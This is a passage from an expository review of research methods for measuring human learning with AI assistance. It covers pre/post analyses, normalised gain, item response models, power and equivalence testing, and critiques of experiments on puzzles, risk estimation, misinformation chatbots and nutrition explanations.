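The two analyses disagree partly because they make different assumptions about what would have happened without the AI. Difference scores work if both groups would have changed by the same amount, but beginners often improve faster than experts. Adjustment works if the pre-test captures every relevant difference between the groups, which an eight-question test can't do. Van Breukelen (2006), in *ANCOVA versus change from baseline had more power in randomized studies*, considers difference scores less biased for existing groups, but recommends two control groups and two pre-tests. A second pre-test can show whether the gap between the groups was already growing. If the two analyses disagree and there is only one pre-test, it's better to report both results than to pick one.

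Covariance adjustment is right in one common non-random design, where researchers assign people to groups by their pre-test scores. A company might, for example, give an AI tutor only to staff who score below average. In Mary and colleagues' example of such a design, the low scorers rise from 5.5 to 7.0 and the high scorers fall from 14.5 to 13.0, purely through regression to the mean. Difference scores make the intervention look effective, but covariance adjustment gives adjusted averages of 10.4 and 9.6, which don't differ significantly.

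### Normalised gain and normalised change

Physics teachers often measure learning by *normalised gain*, the gain divided by the largest gain that was possible:

g = (post-test − pre-test) / (maximum − pre-test)

Gajos and Mamykina made this kind of adjustment for the ceiling on their nutrition test. It gives more weight to each extra correct answer when someone starts high, because they have less room to improve. The difference is large on an eight-question test, where going from 7 to 8 scores 1.0, the highest possible result, and going from 4 to 5 scores 0.25.

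Losses are stranger still. A person who falls from 7 to 6 scores −1.0, and one who falls from 7 to 4 scores −3.0. Marx and Cummings (2007), in *Normalized change*, proposed dividing losses by the largest possible loss instead:

c = (post-test − pre-test) / pre-test, if the score fell

The fall from 7 to 6 then scores −0.14. This prevents huge negative values but treats gains and losses unequally. If one person goes from 7 to 8 and another from 8 to 7, their average difference score is zero, but their average normalised change is +0.44. According to PhysPort's *Normalized gain*, a guide for physics teachers, Marx and Cummings regard the greater weight on gains as an advantage. It is a serious drawback when testing whether people learned at all, because chance alone can produce a positive average.

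For the six invented trainees in the control group, the conclusion depends on which score the researcher chooses. A researcher could report that they stayed the same on average using the difference score (0), got worse using normalised gain (−0.17) or improved using normalised change (+0.05).

Normalised gain is less erratic when teachers calculate it from class averages, but physicists still argue about that use. Nissen and colleagues objected that it favours classes with high pre-test scores. Coletta and Steinert replied that this apparent bias came from leaving other variables out of the analysis, and that normalised gain is more informative for teachers than a standardised difference. Their argument concerns large sets of classes. For a randomised study with short tests, covariance adjustment uses the pre-test without giving one lucky answer four times the weight of another.

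### Models of individual answers

A total score treats every question alike. Researchers can instead model each answer, with one term for the person and another for the question:

ln[P / (1 − P)] = θ − q + g × T + c × T × G

*P* is the probability of a right answer, θ is the person's initial ability and *q* is the question's difficulty. *T* is 0 on the pre-test and 1 on the post-test, and *G* is 1 in the AI group. The coefficient *g* is the improvement that both groups share, and *c* is the extra improvement in the AI group. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which is 0 when *P* is 50% and 1 when *P* is about 73%.

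Because the model uses odds, the same amount of learning adds fewer percentage points near the ceiling. If *c* is 0.5, someone with a 50% chance of a right answer moves to 62%, and someone with an 88% chance moves to 92%. The model handles the ceiling more sensibly than normalised gain does.

*Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (2024) recommends this kind of model, called an explanatory item response model, for clinical trials. With fixed question difficulties, it is the same as the Rasch model, a standard in educational testing. It handles missing answers better than total scores do, and it can estimate standardised effects without the shrinkage that measurement error causes. It also helps when people see different questions, provided the sets of questions overlap enough for researchers to compare their difficulty.

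Researchers usually assume that people's abilities follow a bell curve. A model with this assumption moves extreme estimates towards the average, especially for people who answered few questions, so a lucky score of 8 out of 8 doesn't count as perfect knowledge.

Questions can differ more than people do. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, fitted a model of this kind to 3,840 decisions about listings. The listings' difficulties had a standard deviation of 0.93 in log-odds, enough to raise a 50% chance of success to 72%. The estimated variation between participants was almost zero. Averaging over the listings would have hidden this difference.

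The AI may also teach the answers to some questions but not others. For example, someone might learn which foods are fatty but nothing about fibre. A model with a single *c* leaves out this variation, which can make the result look more certain than it is. In simulations, Lee (2025, *Reliability-Targeted Simulation of Item Response Data*) found that ignoring such variation led to too many false positives, even with more informative tests. Researchers can let *c* differ between questions, but eight questions are rarely enough to estimate how much it differs.

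When everyone answers the same questions and few answers are missing, a model of individual answers may lead to the same conclusion as a comparison of averages. For example, the main analysis in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) modelled every answer to the final test, which had six questions without AI. A check using one average per person led to the same conclusion.

Similar models can separate people's ability alone from their ability with an AI. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes a study by Riedl and Weidmann in which a model that estimated these two abilities separately for each person predicted the answers clearly better than a model with one ability. Assisted performance is therefore a poor substitute for a knowledge test, even when researchers correct for question difficulty.

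### A study of learning with logic puzzles

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) used a model of hidden ability to study what people learn while AI help is available. Participants worked on puzzles in which five clues fixed the order of six objects. They had two attempts at each puzzle, and after the first they found out how many objects were in the right place but not which ones. Everyone saw the solution after every puzzle, so they all got outcome feedback.

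The first phase was a pre-test without AI, which lasted eight minutes or until people had done at least four puzzles. The second lasted 20 minutes, and the third was a post-test like the first. Wu and colleagues randomly assigned people to three groups for the second phase. One group had no AI. The other two could click for help as often as they liked, and each click revealed the correct position of one randomly chosen object. People earned one point for each puzzle they solved, and each request deducted 0.1 points in the low-cost group and 0.18 in the high-cost group.

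The help came from a simulated assistant that was always right and gave no explanations. The two groups also faced similar prices. With each point worth 15 cents, a request cost 1.5 cents in one group and 2.7 cents in the other.

Wu and colleagues recruited 150 people online and analysed 124, with 42 in the no-AI group, 43 in the low-cost group and 39 in the high-cost group. They excluded 14 people for spending time away from the screen, eight because their account of whether they had used the AI didn't match the records, and four for failing an attention check, taking an extreme amount of time or answering at random. Only people with access to the AI answered the question about using it, so the eight whose accounts didn't match must all have come from the two AI groups.

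#### What random assignment shows

The main outcome was the number of objects people placed correctly per minute. It rose by 1.95 in the no-AI group, 1.66 in the high-cost group and 1.32 in the low-cost group. We'd expect this order if easy access to answers reduces learning, but the evidence is weak. Wu and colleagues report that the low-cost group gained less than the no-AI group at p < 0.10 on a one-sided test, but p is about 0.2 on the usual two-sided test. The difference of 0.63 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.3 to 1.6, so low-cost help might have prevented most of the learning that would otherwise have happened, or might have increased it slightly.

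The prices may not have changed behaviour much either. The low-cost group made 6.67 requests on average and the high-cost group 3.33, but requests varied so much between people that this difference also reached only p < 0.10 on a one-sided test.

The clearest difference between the randomised groups was in speed. On the post-test, the low-cost group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 in the no-AI group (p = 0.01) and 87 in the high-cost group. Accuracy was almost the same in all three. People in the low-cost group may have practised less and so become less fluent, or they may have needed time to get used to working alone again. A delayed test could help distinguish these explanations, but the study didn't include one.

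#### Comparing users with non-users

Wu and colleagues also compared people who asked for help at least once with people who never did. On the post-test, users placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, while the 75 non-users placed 3.86, up 90% from 2.03. But 33 of the non-users could have asked for help and chose not to. They made up about 40% of everyone who had access. People who find the puzzles hard have more reason to ask, so users might have done worse on the post-test even if the help had no effect on learning.

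The researchers then predicted each person's post-test rate from their rate in the second phase. On average, the predictions were 0.22 too high for users and 0.15 too low for non-users. This is good evidence that assisted performance overstates what people can do alone, but it doesn't show that the help reduced anyone's ability.

#### The model, equation by equation

The model treats accuracy and speed as two noisy signs of one hidden ability. For person *i* on the pre-test,

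A₁ = μ_A + θ₁ + error

R₁ = μ_R − θ₁ + error

*A* is accuracy and *R* is the logarithm of response time, both on a standardised scale. The constants μ_A and μ_R are the same for everyone. Ability, θ₁, has a minus sign in the second equation because more able people should take less time.

The second part describes how much the person's ability changes:

δ = α₀ + α_θ × θ₁ + α_solo × Solo + error

"Solo" is the share of time on each second-phase puzzle that a person worked before asking for help, averaged over the puzzles. It is 100% for anyone who never asked. α₀ is the expected change for someone with average ability and an average solo share. α_θ lets the expected change vary with starting ability, and α_solo shows whether people who worked alone for longer improved more.

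The last part adds the change to the initial ability and repeats the first two equations for the post-test:

θ₃ = θ₁ + δ

A₃ = μ_A + θ₃ + error

R₃ = μ_R − θ₃ + error

The constants stay the same, which puts both tests on one scale. Unlike a difference score, δ is separate from the error terms, so a lucky post-test doesn't count as learning if the errors in accuracy and speed are unrelated. But someone who was confused by the instructions at first would be both slow and inaccurate on the pre-test, so the model would underestimate their initial ability and overestimate how much they learned.

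This could partly explain the estimate for α_θ, which was −0.531 (95% credible interval −0.756 to −0.307). Wu and colleagues take it to mean that weaker people had more room to improve. The model also uses one average per person for each phase, so unlike the models of individual answers, it can't correct for some people getting harder puzzles, which the researchers acknowledge.

#### Working alone and asking for help

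The average improvement, α₀, was 0.668 (0.485 to 0.851). People who worked alone for a larger share of the time improved more (α_solo = 0.125, 0.002 to 0.246). In the model, working alone for one more minute out of 20 was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% shorter response times on the post-test.

When Wu and colleagues replaced solo share with the number of requests, the coefficient was 0.0004 (−0.122 to 0.124). They conclude that independent reasoning matters more than how often people use AI. They may be right, but the interval for requests extends almost to −0.125, which would be an association as strong as the one for solo share. Solo share predicted the post-test scores of people left out of the model slightly better than requests did, but Wu and colleagues call the differences modest. When they added the price groups to the model, α_solo fell to 0.114 and its interval included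 zero (−0.017 to 0.245).

Solo share is also a rough measure of thinking. A person who asks for one position immediately and then reasons for two minutes scores much lower than a person who stares at the screen for two minutes before asking. Since 75 of the 124 people had a solo share of 100%, the coefficient also depends heavily on the comparison between users and non-users.

All these results are associations, as the researchers say, because they randomised the price of help, not how long people worked alone. Patient or interested people may wait longer before asking and also learn more from each solution. A stronger test would randomly assign some people to wait two minutes before they could ask for help and give others the same help at once.

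### Planning a study

Planning starts with the smallest gain that would matter in practice. A hospital might decide that training with an AI is worthwhile only if trainees classify one more scan correctly in every 20, a gain of 5 percentage points. Researchers divide that gain by the standard deviation of test scores to get the standardised effect *d*. A 5-point gain gives a *d* of 0.5 if the standard deviation is 10 points, but 0.2 if it is 25 points.

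For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% level, the formula in Walters and colleagues gives

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

This is about 393 people for *d* = 0.2 and 63 for *d* = 0.5, or 64 with a small correction. Multiplying these numbers by the error variances given earlier shows how many fewer or more people each analysis needs.

| People needed per group | d = 0.2 | d = 0.5 |
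|---|---|---|
| Post-test only | 393 | 64 |
| Difference scores, r = 0.3 | 550 | 90 |
| Difference scores, r = 0.7 | 236 | 38 |
| Covariance adjustment, r = 0.3 | 358 | 58 |
| Covariance adjustment, r = 0.7 | 200 | 33 |

Assuming a low correlation is safer than assuming a high one, especially for a delayed test, because Walters and colleagues found that correlations fell as the time between measurements grew. The formula can also help judge finished studies. With just over 40 people per group, the logic-puzzle study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 0.6 or larger. The difference between its low-cost and no-AI groups was about 0.28, which would take about 200 people per group to detect reliably without adjustment.

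#### More questions or more people

The next decision is how many questions each person should answer. Jewsbury (2026), in *Group-Level Inference with Micro-Assessments*, studied this for Duolingo, which has millions of learners but doesn't want to take up much of their time. In his design, each person gets a few random questions from a large pool of questions of known difficulty. By his formula, detecting a *d* of 0.2 between two groups takes about 1,400 people per group with one question each, 590 with five, 490 with ten and 440 with twenty. In his simulations, using more than ten questions made very little difference.

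The benefit of a longer test levels off because people differ in ability, and more questions can't remove those differences. But a pre-test can remove much of their effect on the comparison, and Jewsbury's calculations don't include one. So longer tests help a small study with a pre-test much more than his figures imply.

Suppose an eight-question test has a reliability of 0.4. A test with 28 questions of the same quality would have a reliability of 0.7. If the AI raises true knowledge by half a standard deviation and everyone otherwise keeps their place in the ranking, the numbers are as follows.

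| People needed per group | 8 questions | 28 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Post-test only | 157 | 90 |
| Covariance adjustment | 132 | 46 |

With adjustment, the longer tests reduce the number of people needed by almost two-thirds. The reduction will be smaller when people learn at different rates, because their ranks will change and weaken the correlation. Each person also has to answer 56 questions in total. A hospital with 100 trainees might accept that, since it can't recruit another 160.

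#### Simulating the study

It's worth simulating the whole study before recruiting anyone, because formulas don't cover everything that can happen in it. Researchers invent people with different abilities and questions with different difficulties, preferably based on a pilot. They generate answers, remove some people to represent dropouts, and run the planned analysis. They repeat this a thousand times and count how often the result is significant. It should be significant in at least 80% of runs if the simulation includes a real effect, and in about 5% if it doesn't. If the second figure is much higher than 5%, the analysis is faulty.

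Simulated tests shouldn't be more reliable than the real ones. Lee examined 25 common ways of generating test data and found reliabilities from 0.52 to 0.93, which researchers often hadn't chosen deliberately. A simulation with a reliability of 0.9 will make a study with eight questions look far more powerful than it is. If researchers want to draw conclusions about questions that weren't on the test, the simulation should also let the AI's effect vary between questions.

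Researchers should fix their exclusion rules at this stage and apply them in the simulation. Any rule that uses information from after random assignment should apply in the same way to every group. Wu and colleagues excluded eight people based on their accounts of using the AI, but this rule couldn't apply to the control group, which had no AI. They could have kept those eight people in the main comparison and excluded them only when analysing how people used the help.

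#### Testing for no learning

To support a claim that people learned nothing, researchers need an *equivalence test*, because a nonsignificant result isn't enough. Before collecting data, they choose a margin, usually the smallest gain that matters. Afterwards, they check whether the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely between a loss and a gain of that size. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a gain as large as the margin and one against an equally large loss.

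For example, suppose the margin is half a question and the AI group gains 0.1 questions more than the control group. If the standard error is 0.2, the 90% interval runs from −0.23 to 0.43, and researchers can conclude that any effect is too small to matter. If the standard error is 0.4, the interval runs from −0.56 to 0.76. The estimate is the same, but researchers can't rule out a useful gain or a harmful loss.

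*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports the smallest effects it could reliably detect, 3.7 percentage points for a main effect and 5.9 for an interaction, and does not treat smaller effects as absent. This is a sensible first step, but readers still need the interval from the results to conclude that an effect is small, because those figures only describe what the design could detect.

Equivalence tests need slightly more people than ordinary tests. If the true effect is exactly zero, a study needs about 429 people per group, before adjustment, to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, and about 69 per group for a margin of 0.5. With 40 people per group, the margin would have to be about 0.65, so a study of that size could claim to show that people learned nothing only by treating quite a large effect as negligible.

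## Following learning across many rounds and sessions

A pre-test and a post-test give two points on a learning curve, and very different curves can pass through the same two points. Suppose people work with an AI in three sessions, two weeks apart, and take an unassisted test at the start and end of each session. The average scores below are invented.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
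| Start of session | 50% | 54% | 58% |
| End of session | 62% | 66% | 70% |

If people start at 50%, gain 12 points in each of three sessions, and forget 8 points between sessions, they finish at 70%. Researchers who tested only at the beginning and the end would report a gain of 20 points. Two weeks later, the same people would probably score about 62%, so only 12 of those points would have lasted. The two tests would also give the same results if people had learned everything in the first session and nothing in the other two.

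Two tests also miss changes in how people use the AI. The chess study mentioned earlier lasted 12 weeks and had over 200 students, some of whom could ask for help whenever they liked. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, these students asked about five times per game in the first week and 11 times per game by the last. They improved by 30%, compared with 64% for students whose help the system regulated. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that the gap remained in tests weeks after the training. A final test would have revealed the gap, but only the weekly records showed the growing dependence, and they showed it early enough for a teacher to intervene. Results in the training games would have been misleading, because the students who could ask for help played better for much of the programme.

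To follow learning as people work, researchers need to measure how well they do without the AI at many points. They can record people's answers before each piece of advice, switch the AI off for some rounds, or test people at the start of every session. Each method affects the learning or the scores to some extent.

### Answers before the advice

The easiest way to track learning is to have people answer every case alone before they see the AI's suggestion. Each first answer is then a one-question test. Someone's first answer to case 20 can reflect what they learned from the advice on the first 19 cases, but not from the advice on case 20, which they haven't seen yet.

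First answers may understate what people know, because someone who can revise an answer has less reason to think hard about it. If people get more careless as they come to trust the AI, their first answers will get worse even if their knowledge hasn't changed. Paying people for accurate first answers should help. Having to answer first also makes people think about each case, so the results may not apply to a system that shows its suggestion immediately.

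*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2023) used people's first answers, given before any advice, to measure learning in an online experiment with 1,096 people. Each person read short descriptions of 50 criminal defendants and estimated the chance that each one, if released, would miss their trial or be arrested again before it. Depending on their group, people might then see an algorithm's estimate and revise their own. The participants never found out what the defendants had done.

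| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | First estimates at least as accurate as the algorithm's |
|---|---|
| Never | 52.5% |
| In about a quarter of cases, chosen at random | 56.8% |
| Always | 58.0% |
| Only when it was closer to the truth than theirs | 60.6% |
| When a model predicted that it would be closer | 62.5% |

Only the two groups with selective advice (the last two rows) improved significantly on this measure between the first 25 cases and the last 25.

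Differences in effort could explain part of this, because people who always saw the algorithm's estimate could always revise their own, while people whose advice depended on the model had to keep their first estimate in 63% of cases. But people who got advice at random had to keep theirs even more often, and their first estimates were no better than those of people who always got advice. So effort probably doesn't explain why selective advice did better than random advice.

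The measure of accuracy is a bigger problem. People gave their estimates in steps of 10 percentage points, and Noti and Chen rounded the algorithm's estimates in the same way. Anyone who gave the same number as the algorithm counted as at least as accurate, so people could raise their score just by learning to imitate it. When Noti and Chen compared first estimates with what the defendants had done, they found much weaker signs of learning. The one group that improved over time on both accuracy scores saw the algorithm's estimate only when it was closer to the truth.

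That group had an advantage that no real system could provide. If someone estimated a risk of 20% and then saw an estimate of 40%, the defendant must have broken the release terms, because otherwise 20% would have been closer. The advice therefore revealed some outcomes, which is close to giving outcome feedback.

People who always saw the algorithm's estimate also learned to avoid estimating zero risk, which the algorithm never did. They estimated zero in only 2.2% of cases, compared with 10.5% for people without advice and 11% for people who received advice chosen by the model. When people without advice estimated zero, they were more accurate than on average. Noti and Chen could detect this change only because they had recorded people's own estimates before each piece of advice.

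### Rounds without the AI

Researchers can instead switch the AI off for an occasional round. People then have no advice to wait for, so they have more reason to try. But these rounds give them practice at working alone, which they might not get in ordinary use, and people who expect such a round may study the AI's advice more closely. Trattner therefore treats unassisted rounds as part of the experience whose effects the study measures. He also distinguishes answers to the first question in a round from later answers, which can reflect what people learned earlier in the round.

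Even a few unassisted rounds can change conclusions about who performs well. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who scored higher with an AI tended to score lower without it (a correlation of −0.31 among 97 people). They may have learned less because they let the AI do more of the work, or weaker people may have relied on it more from the start. After working alone, people who had used the AI also rated their success higher than the control group did, although they had not performed reliably better. A manager who chose people to work alone based on their assisted scores or self-ratings could easily choose the wrong ones.

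In *Learning with AI Assistance*, Karny, Mayer and colleagues (2024) had 189 people play a game in which they steered a square around a circular field to catch moving targets worth different numbers of points. An algorithm planned up to three targets ahead and marked where to click next. Everyone played four rounds of four minutes. One group never had the algorithm's help, one always had it, one had it only in the first two rounds, and one had it only in the last two.

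People who always had help scored about 10 percentage points higher than people who never had it. When the third group lost its help, its scores fell, but not significantly below those of people who never had help. Karny and colleagues conclude that AI can improve performance on tasks like this without significant risk to people's own skill. They suggest that people have little thinking to hand over to AI in a game of quick perceptual decisions, and they expect more dependence in tasks that need strategy.

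The results are too imprecise for that conclusion. With 48 people in each of these groups, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.57 standard deviations or larger. The paper gives no interval for the difference, and readers can't calculate one because the printed test statistic (t = 0.039) would give a p-value of 0.97, not the 0.52 printed beside it.

Averaging scores over rounds 3 and 4 could also hide much of the algorithm's effect on learning. Scores in the group without help rose over the first three rounds and then levelled off, so people learned most of what they were going to learn in about 12 minutes. If the algorithm's help had slowed learning, the people who lost it would have been furthest behind at the start of round 3 and might have caught up by the end of round 4. Scores for each minute after the switch would be a better test.

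### Tests at the start of every session

An unassisted test at the start of a session measures what people have kept since the last one, before that day's work tires them. From the second session on, this gives researchers a delayed test without an extra appointment. The main drawback is the number of questions needed. Six sessions with ten questions each require 60, and the six sets must be equally hard on average.

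Frequent testing can also help people remember. In *Misinformation interventions decay rapidly without an immediate posttest*, Capewell, Maertens and colleagues ran two studies, with 503 and 673 people, of a video and a game that teach people to recognise misleading content. The benefits faded quickly unless people took a test straight after the training. A study that tests people in every session may therefore overestimate how much they would retain from ordinary use of the same AI.

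A test before any training seems to have less effect. Roozenbeek, Maertens and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling Item and Testing Effects in Inoculation Research on Online Misinformation*, found that a pre-test didn't change the results of this kind of training, although the choice of news items did somewhat. The two findings are compatible because people taking a pre-test can't rehearse what they haven't learned yet.

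People also drop out of studies with several sessions. If a study starts with 50 strong people who would score 80% on every test and 50 weak people who would score 50%, the average is 65%. If 5 of the strong and 30 of the weak drop out, the average rises to 71%, although nobody has learned anything. Researchers can avoid this false gain by analysing only people who attended every session, but their results then apply only to people who stay. Dropout that differs between randomly assigned groups can also make those groups no longer comparable, just as uneven exclusions can.

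### A month of judging the news

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, tested people before and after they used AI in each of three sessions, at weeks 0, 2 and 4. They recruited 105 people online, but 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks, leaving 67.

In each session, people first judged four news items alone. Each item was a headline with a picture, and two of the four were fake. They then discussed each item with a GPT-4o chatbot, which tried to persuade them of the right answer, before judging the item again. Finally, they judged four new items alone. The researchers had started with 55 items and removed the six that the chatbot got wrong.

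| | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same items, after the chatbot's help compared with before | +21.3 | |
| Start of session, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 | −15.3 to 1.7 |
| New items after AI use, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 | −23.8 to −6.8 |

(The last interval follows from the published test statistic.)

The 21-point rise is in assisted performance, since people had just discussed those items with a chatbot that knew the answer. The other two rows measure unassisted performance at different times. Scores at the start of the week 4 session show how well people could judge news after two weeks without the chatbot, while scores at the end show how well they could do so minutes after using it, when they might be tired or still getting used to working alone. People could do worse right after each session and be back to normal by the next.

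The title's claim about lasting skills depends on the start-of-session scores. The interval for the change in these scores has an upper end of 1.7 points, so the conversations probably didn't produce a lasting gain of even 2 points, assuming the items were equally hard each week and scores would have stayed the same without the conversations. But the interval also includes a loss of 15 points.

MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?*, a summary for general readers, says that some people got worse "the more they used AI chatbots". But the decline was in the group's average, and everyone discussed the same number of items, so the result doesn't show that heavier users declined more.

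#### What the study could detect

Each average comes from 67 × 4 = 268 judgements. If people are right about half the time, the standard error of a change between two sessions is

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 268) = 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points

The true change has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 12 points, for the study to have an 80% chance of a significant result. The published interval implies the same standard error. If people's lasting ability had fallen by 5 points, the study would have missed it about four times in five.

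In Rani and colleagues' study, accuracy fell 8.5 points more after AI use than at the start of sessions. They argue that this suggests short-term dependence or fatigue, but the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

The paper reports 1,512 ratings per phase, but 67 people judging four items in each of three sessions would produce only 804. Even all 105 recruits would have produced only 1,260. The paper's other figures fit 804 much better. Dividing the 7,203 recorded chatbot exchanges by 804 gives about nine per item, which matches the paper's average. The test of the decline after AI use implies about 657 ratings, which makes sense if the researchers removed about 150 ratings of items that people had seen before. The 1,512 is probably a mistake in the description and not in the analysis.

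#### Lost skill and other explanations

Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group that did the same tasks without AI. The decline after AI use is too large to be explained by random variation in who took part alone, but without that group we can't tell whether the chatbot caused it.

Fatigue is a plausible cause. The sessions took about 40 minutes, and the new items came last, after four conversations. People earned $8 per session however accurate they were. But tiredness or boredom could explain a decline over the month only if they increased from one session to the next. They may have, because by week 4 the task was no longer new and the final test had grown from four items to six, with the addition of two repeats that the researchers didn't count. The conversations had also become slightly longer, from 8.4 exchanges per item to 9.2.

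The items may also have become harder. The researchers distributed 49 items across the three sessions, and their analysis allowed for differences between people but not between items. Suppose each session had its own set of 16 items, and the share of people who get an item right varies between items with a standard deviation of 20 points. Two randomly chosen sets would then differ in average difficulty by a standard deviation of

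20 × √(2/16) = 7 points

This added uncertainty would widen the interval for the 15-point decline just enough to include zero. The researchers say they have made the data public, so others could check this with a model that includes item difficulty. But if no item appeared in more than one session, no analysis could separate harder items from worse judgement.

Almost all of the decline came from fake items. Accuracy on these fell by about 26 points over the month, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. If people had only become more inclined to answer "real", they would have got more of the real items right. They must also have become worse at telling real items from fake ones, or the later fakes were more convincing. Each person judged only two new fake items per session, so a few very good fakes in week 4 could have had a large effect.

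The same 67 people took every test, so dropout can't have produced the decline by changing who was tested. But more than a third of the recruits are missing from the analysis, and they may have responded differently to the chatbot.

If people had lost skill, they should also have done worse at the start of later sessions. They did slightly worse, but the change is too uncertain to count for or against this explanation. Fatigue and harder items seem at least as likely as lost skill. The evidence that people gained no lasting skill is stronger, although it also depends on the items being equally hard.

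#### Signs of dependence in the conversations

Rani and colleagues also looked for growing dependence in what people wrote. They measured agreement with the chatbot by counting words such as "okay", "sure" and "yes". Agreement rose from 20.9% in week 0 to 28.5% in week 4, which they interpret as possible overreliance. But people also type these words when they want to move on. Agreeing more often may also have been sensible, since the chatbot had correctly classified every item in the study. In that case, people were learning that the chatbot was reliable rather than learning to classify the items themselves.

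The researchers then sorted people's comments into five patterns, including 8 "growing skeptics" and 14 "dependency developers". The paper illustrates both of these with comments from the same participant, although the categories are supposed to be separate.

People also did better on new fake items when the chatbot had asked guiding questions (a correlation of 0.29), and the MIT Media Lab summary recommends systems that work this way. But guiding questions were more strongly correlated (0.46) with how accurate people were before they discussed the items. The chatbot may have asked more guiding questions of people who were already good at judging news. To find out whether the questions help, researchers would have to assign them at random.

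#### A more informative version

A better version of this study would include a no-AI group with the same schedule and show every item equally often in each session and in each position. It would also need many more judgements. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the two groups in how much they change, each group would need about 3,100 judgements per test, or 157 people judging 20 items each. The real number would be somewhat higher, because this estimate assumes that everyone in a group changes by about the same amount. If dropout were as high as in Rani and colleagues' study, each group would need to start with about 246 people.

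## Experiments on recommendations and explanations

Several research teams have randomly assigned people to different forms of AI advice and then tested them without it. Some people got an answer, some got reasons, and others got only a signal that a decision was important. Comparing their later scores is the best way to find out which forms of advice teach people something they can use without the AI.

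### Why a ready answer might teach less

Suppose someone has to choose which of two meals has more fat, and an AI system displays the sentence "Avocados are a significant source of fat." To use this fact, they have to look for avocado in both meals and weigh it against the other ingredients. Having applied the fact once, they are more likely to remember it when they see another meal with avocado. If the system also marks one meal as the right choice, they may still read the sentence, but they can choose without using it.

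Gajos and Mamykina based this argument partly on research into navigation aids. Dey and colleagues compared two displays that showed people their position on a map, one of which also had arrows telling them when to turn. People found their way equally well with both but learned significantly more without the arrows. The argument also fits a theory by Chi and colleagues that ranks learning activities from passive to interactive. Reading an explanation next to an answer is fairly passive. Working out which answer the explanation supports is what Chi and colleagues call constructive, and they expect people to learn more from it.

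### Three designs for nutrition advice

Gajos and Mamykina tested the argument in three experiments published in 2022, using the matched questions described earlier. Each person answered three questions about each of eight nutrition facts, one in the pre-test, one during practice and one in the post-test.

In the first experiment, people saw a recommendation and an explanation before they answered the practice question. In the second, they answered first, then saw both and could change their answer. In the third, they saw only the explanation before answering. Each experiment also included two kinds of practice without AI. In both, people answered alone and then found out whether they were right, and in one of them they also got an explanation at that point. Everyone tried all three kinds of practice in their experiment, with different facts randomly assigned to each.

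The table shows average normalised changes from the pre-test, where 1 is the largest possible gain.

| AI design | People | Practice score with AI | Learning with AI | Learning with right-or-wrong feedback | Learning with feedback and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Own answer first, then both | 268 | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
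| Explanation only | 221 | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three designs helped people while they had the AI. Only the explanation on its own taught them significantly more than right-or-wrong feedback did (p = 0.0007), and it taught them about as much as feedback with an explanation. Gajos and Mamykina then repeated the third experiment with new people and found the same significant differences. (They give the size of this sample as both 270 and 300, but their breakdown by gender adds up to 300.)

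The scores are hard to interpret because each person had only two or three questions per condition on each test. Someone who learned nothing and had a 70% chance of getting each question right would still have an average normalised change of about 0.1. This inflates every learning score in the table by a similar amount, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the scores.

None of the experiments directly compared an explanation alone with an explanation plus a recommendation. The explanation alone beat right-or-wrong feedback by 0.204 and the combination beat it by 0.017, so adding the recommendation seems to have reduced the benefit by about 0.19. The standard error of that difference is roughly 0.08, based on the published test statistics. This compares the first experiment, which had mostly unpaid volunteers, with the third, which had mostly paid workers from Mechanical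 Turk. But the repeat of the third experiment used only volunteers, so recruitment probably doesn't explain the result. The screen design might explain some of it, because green arrows pointed to the explanation in the third experiment and to the recommended meal in the other two.

#### A result that doesn't fit

The second experiment is a problem for the argument. People learned no more when they had to think about each question before seeing any advice than when they got right-or-wrong feedback. They learned far more when they answered alone and then got feedback with an explanation (p < 0.0001), even though this feedback also gave them the answer and the reason after they had decided.

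Seeing an answer therefore doesn't always stop people from learning the reason for it. One difference is that the feedback told people for certain whether they were right, whereas they knew the AI might be wrong. Another is that people who saw the AI's advice still had to decide, and could do so by copying the recommendation, while people who got feedback had already answered and only had to read. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may also read an explanation more carefully when it comes as feedback on their own answer, or when they think a human wrote it. Researchers could test some of these possibilities by showing people the AI's advice after they answer but not letting them change their answers.

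People who enjoy effortful thinking learned more from explanations alone than those who enjoy it less, with average learning scores of 0.388 and 0.255 (p = 0.02). The two groups didn't differ significantly when they practised without AI. Explanations alone may be most helpful to people who would have thought about the problem anyway.

Half of the people in the first experiment finished it in six minutes or less, and nobody took a delayed test, so the results are weak evidence about what people would remember the next day. The AI was also always right. A wrong explanation might do more harm when it comes without a recommendation, because people would have to base their answer on it.

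### Simple and opaque models of house prices

An AI system can also be simple enough for people to follow its reasoning. Jiang and colleagues had 288 people predict house prices with help from different machine learning models. Some models were transparent, so people could see the rule that produced each estimate, and these varied in complexity. Others were black boxes that gave only the estimate.

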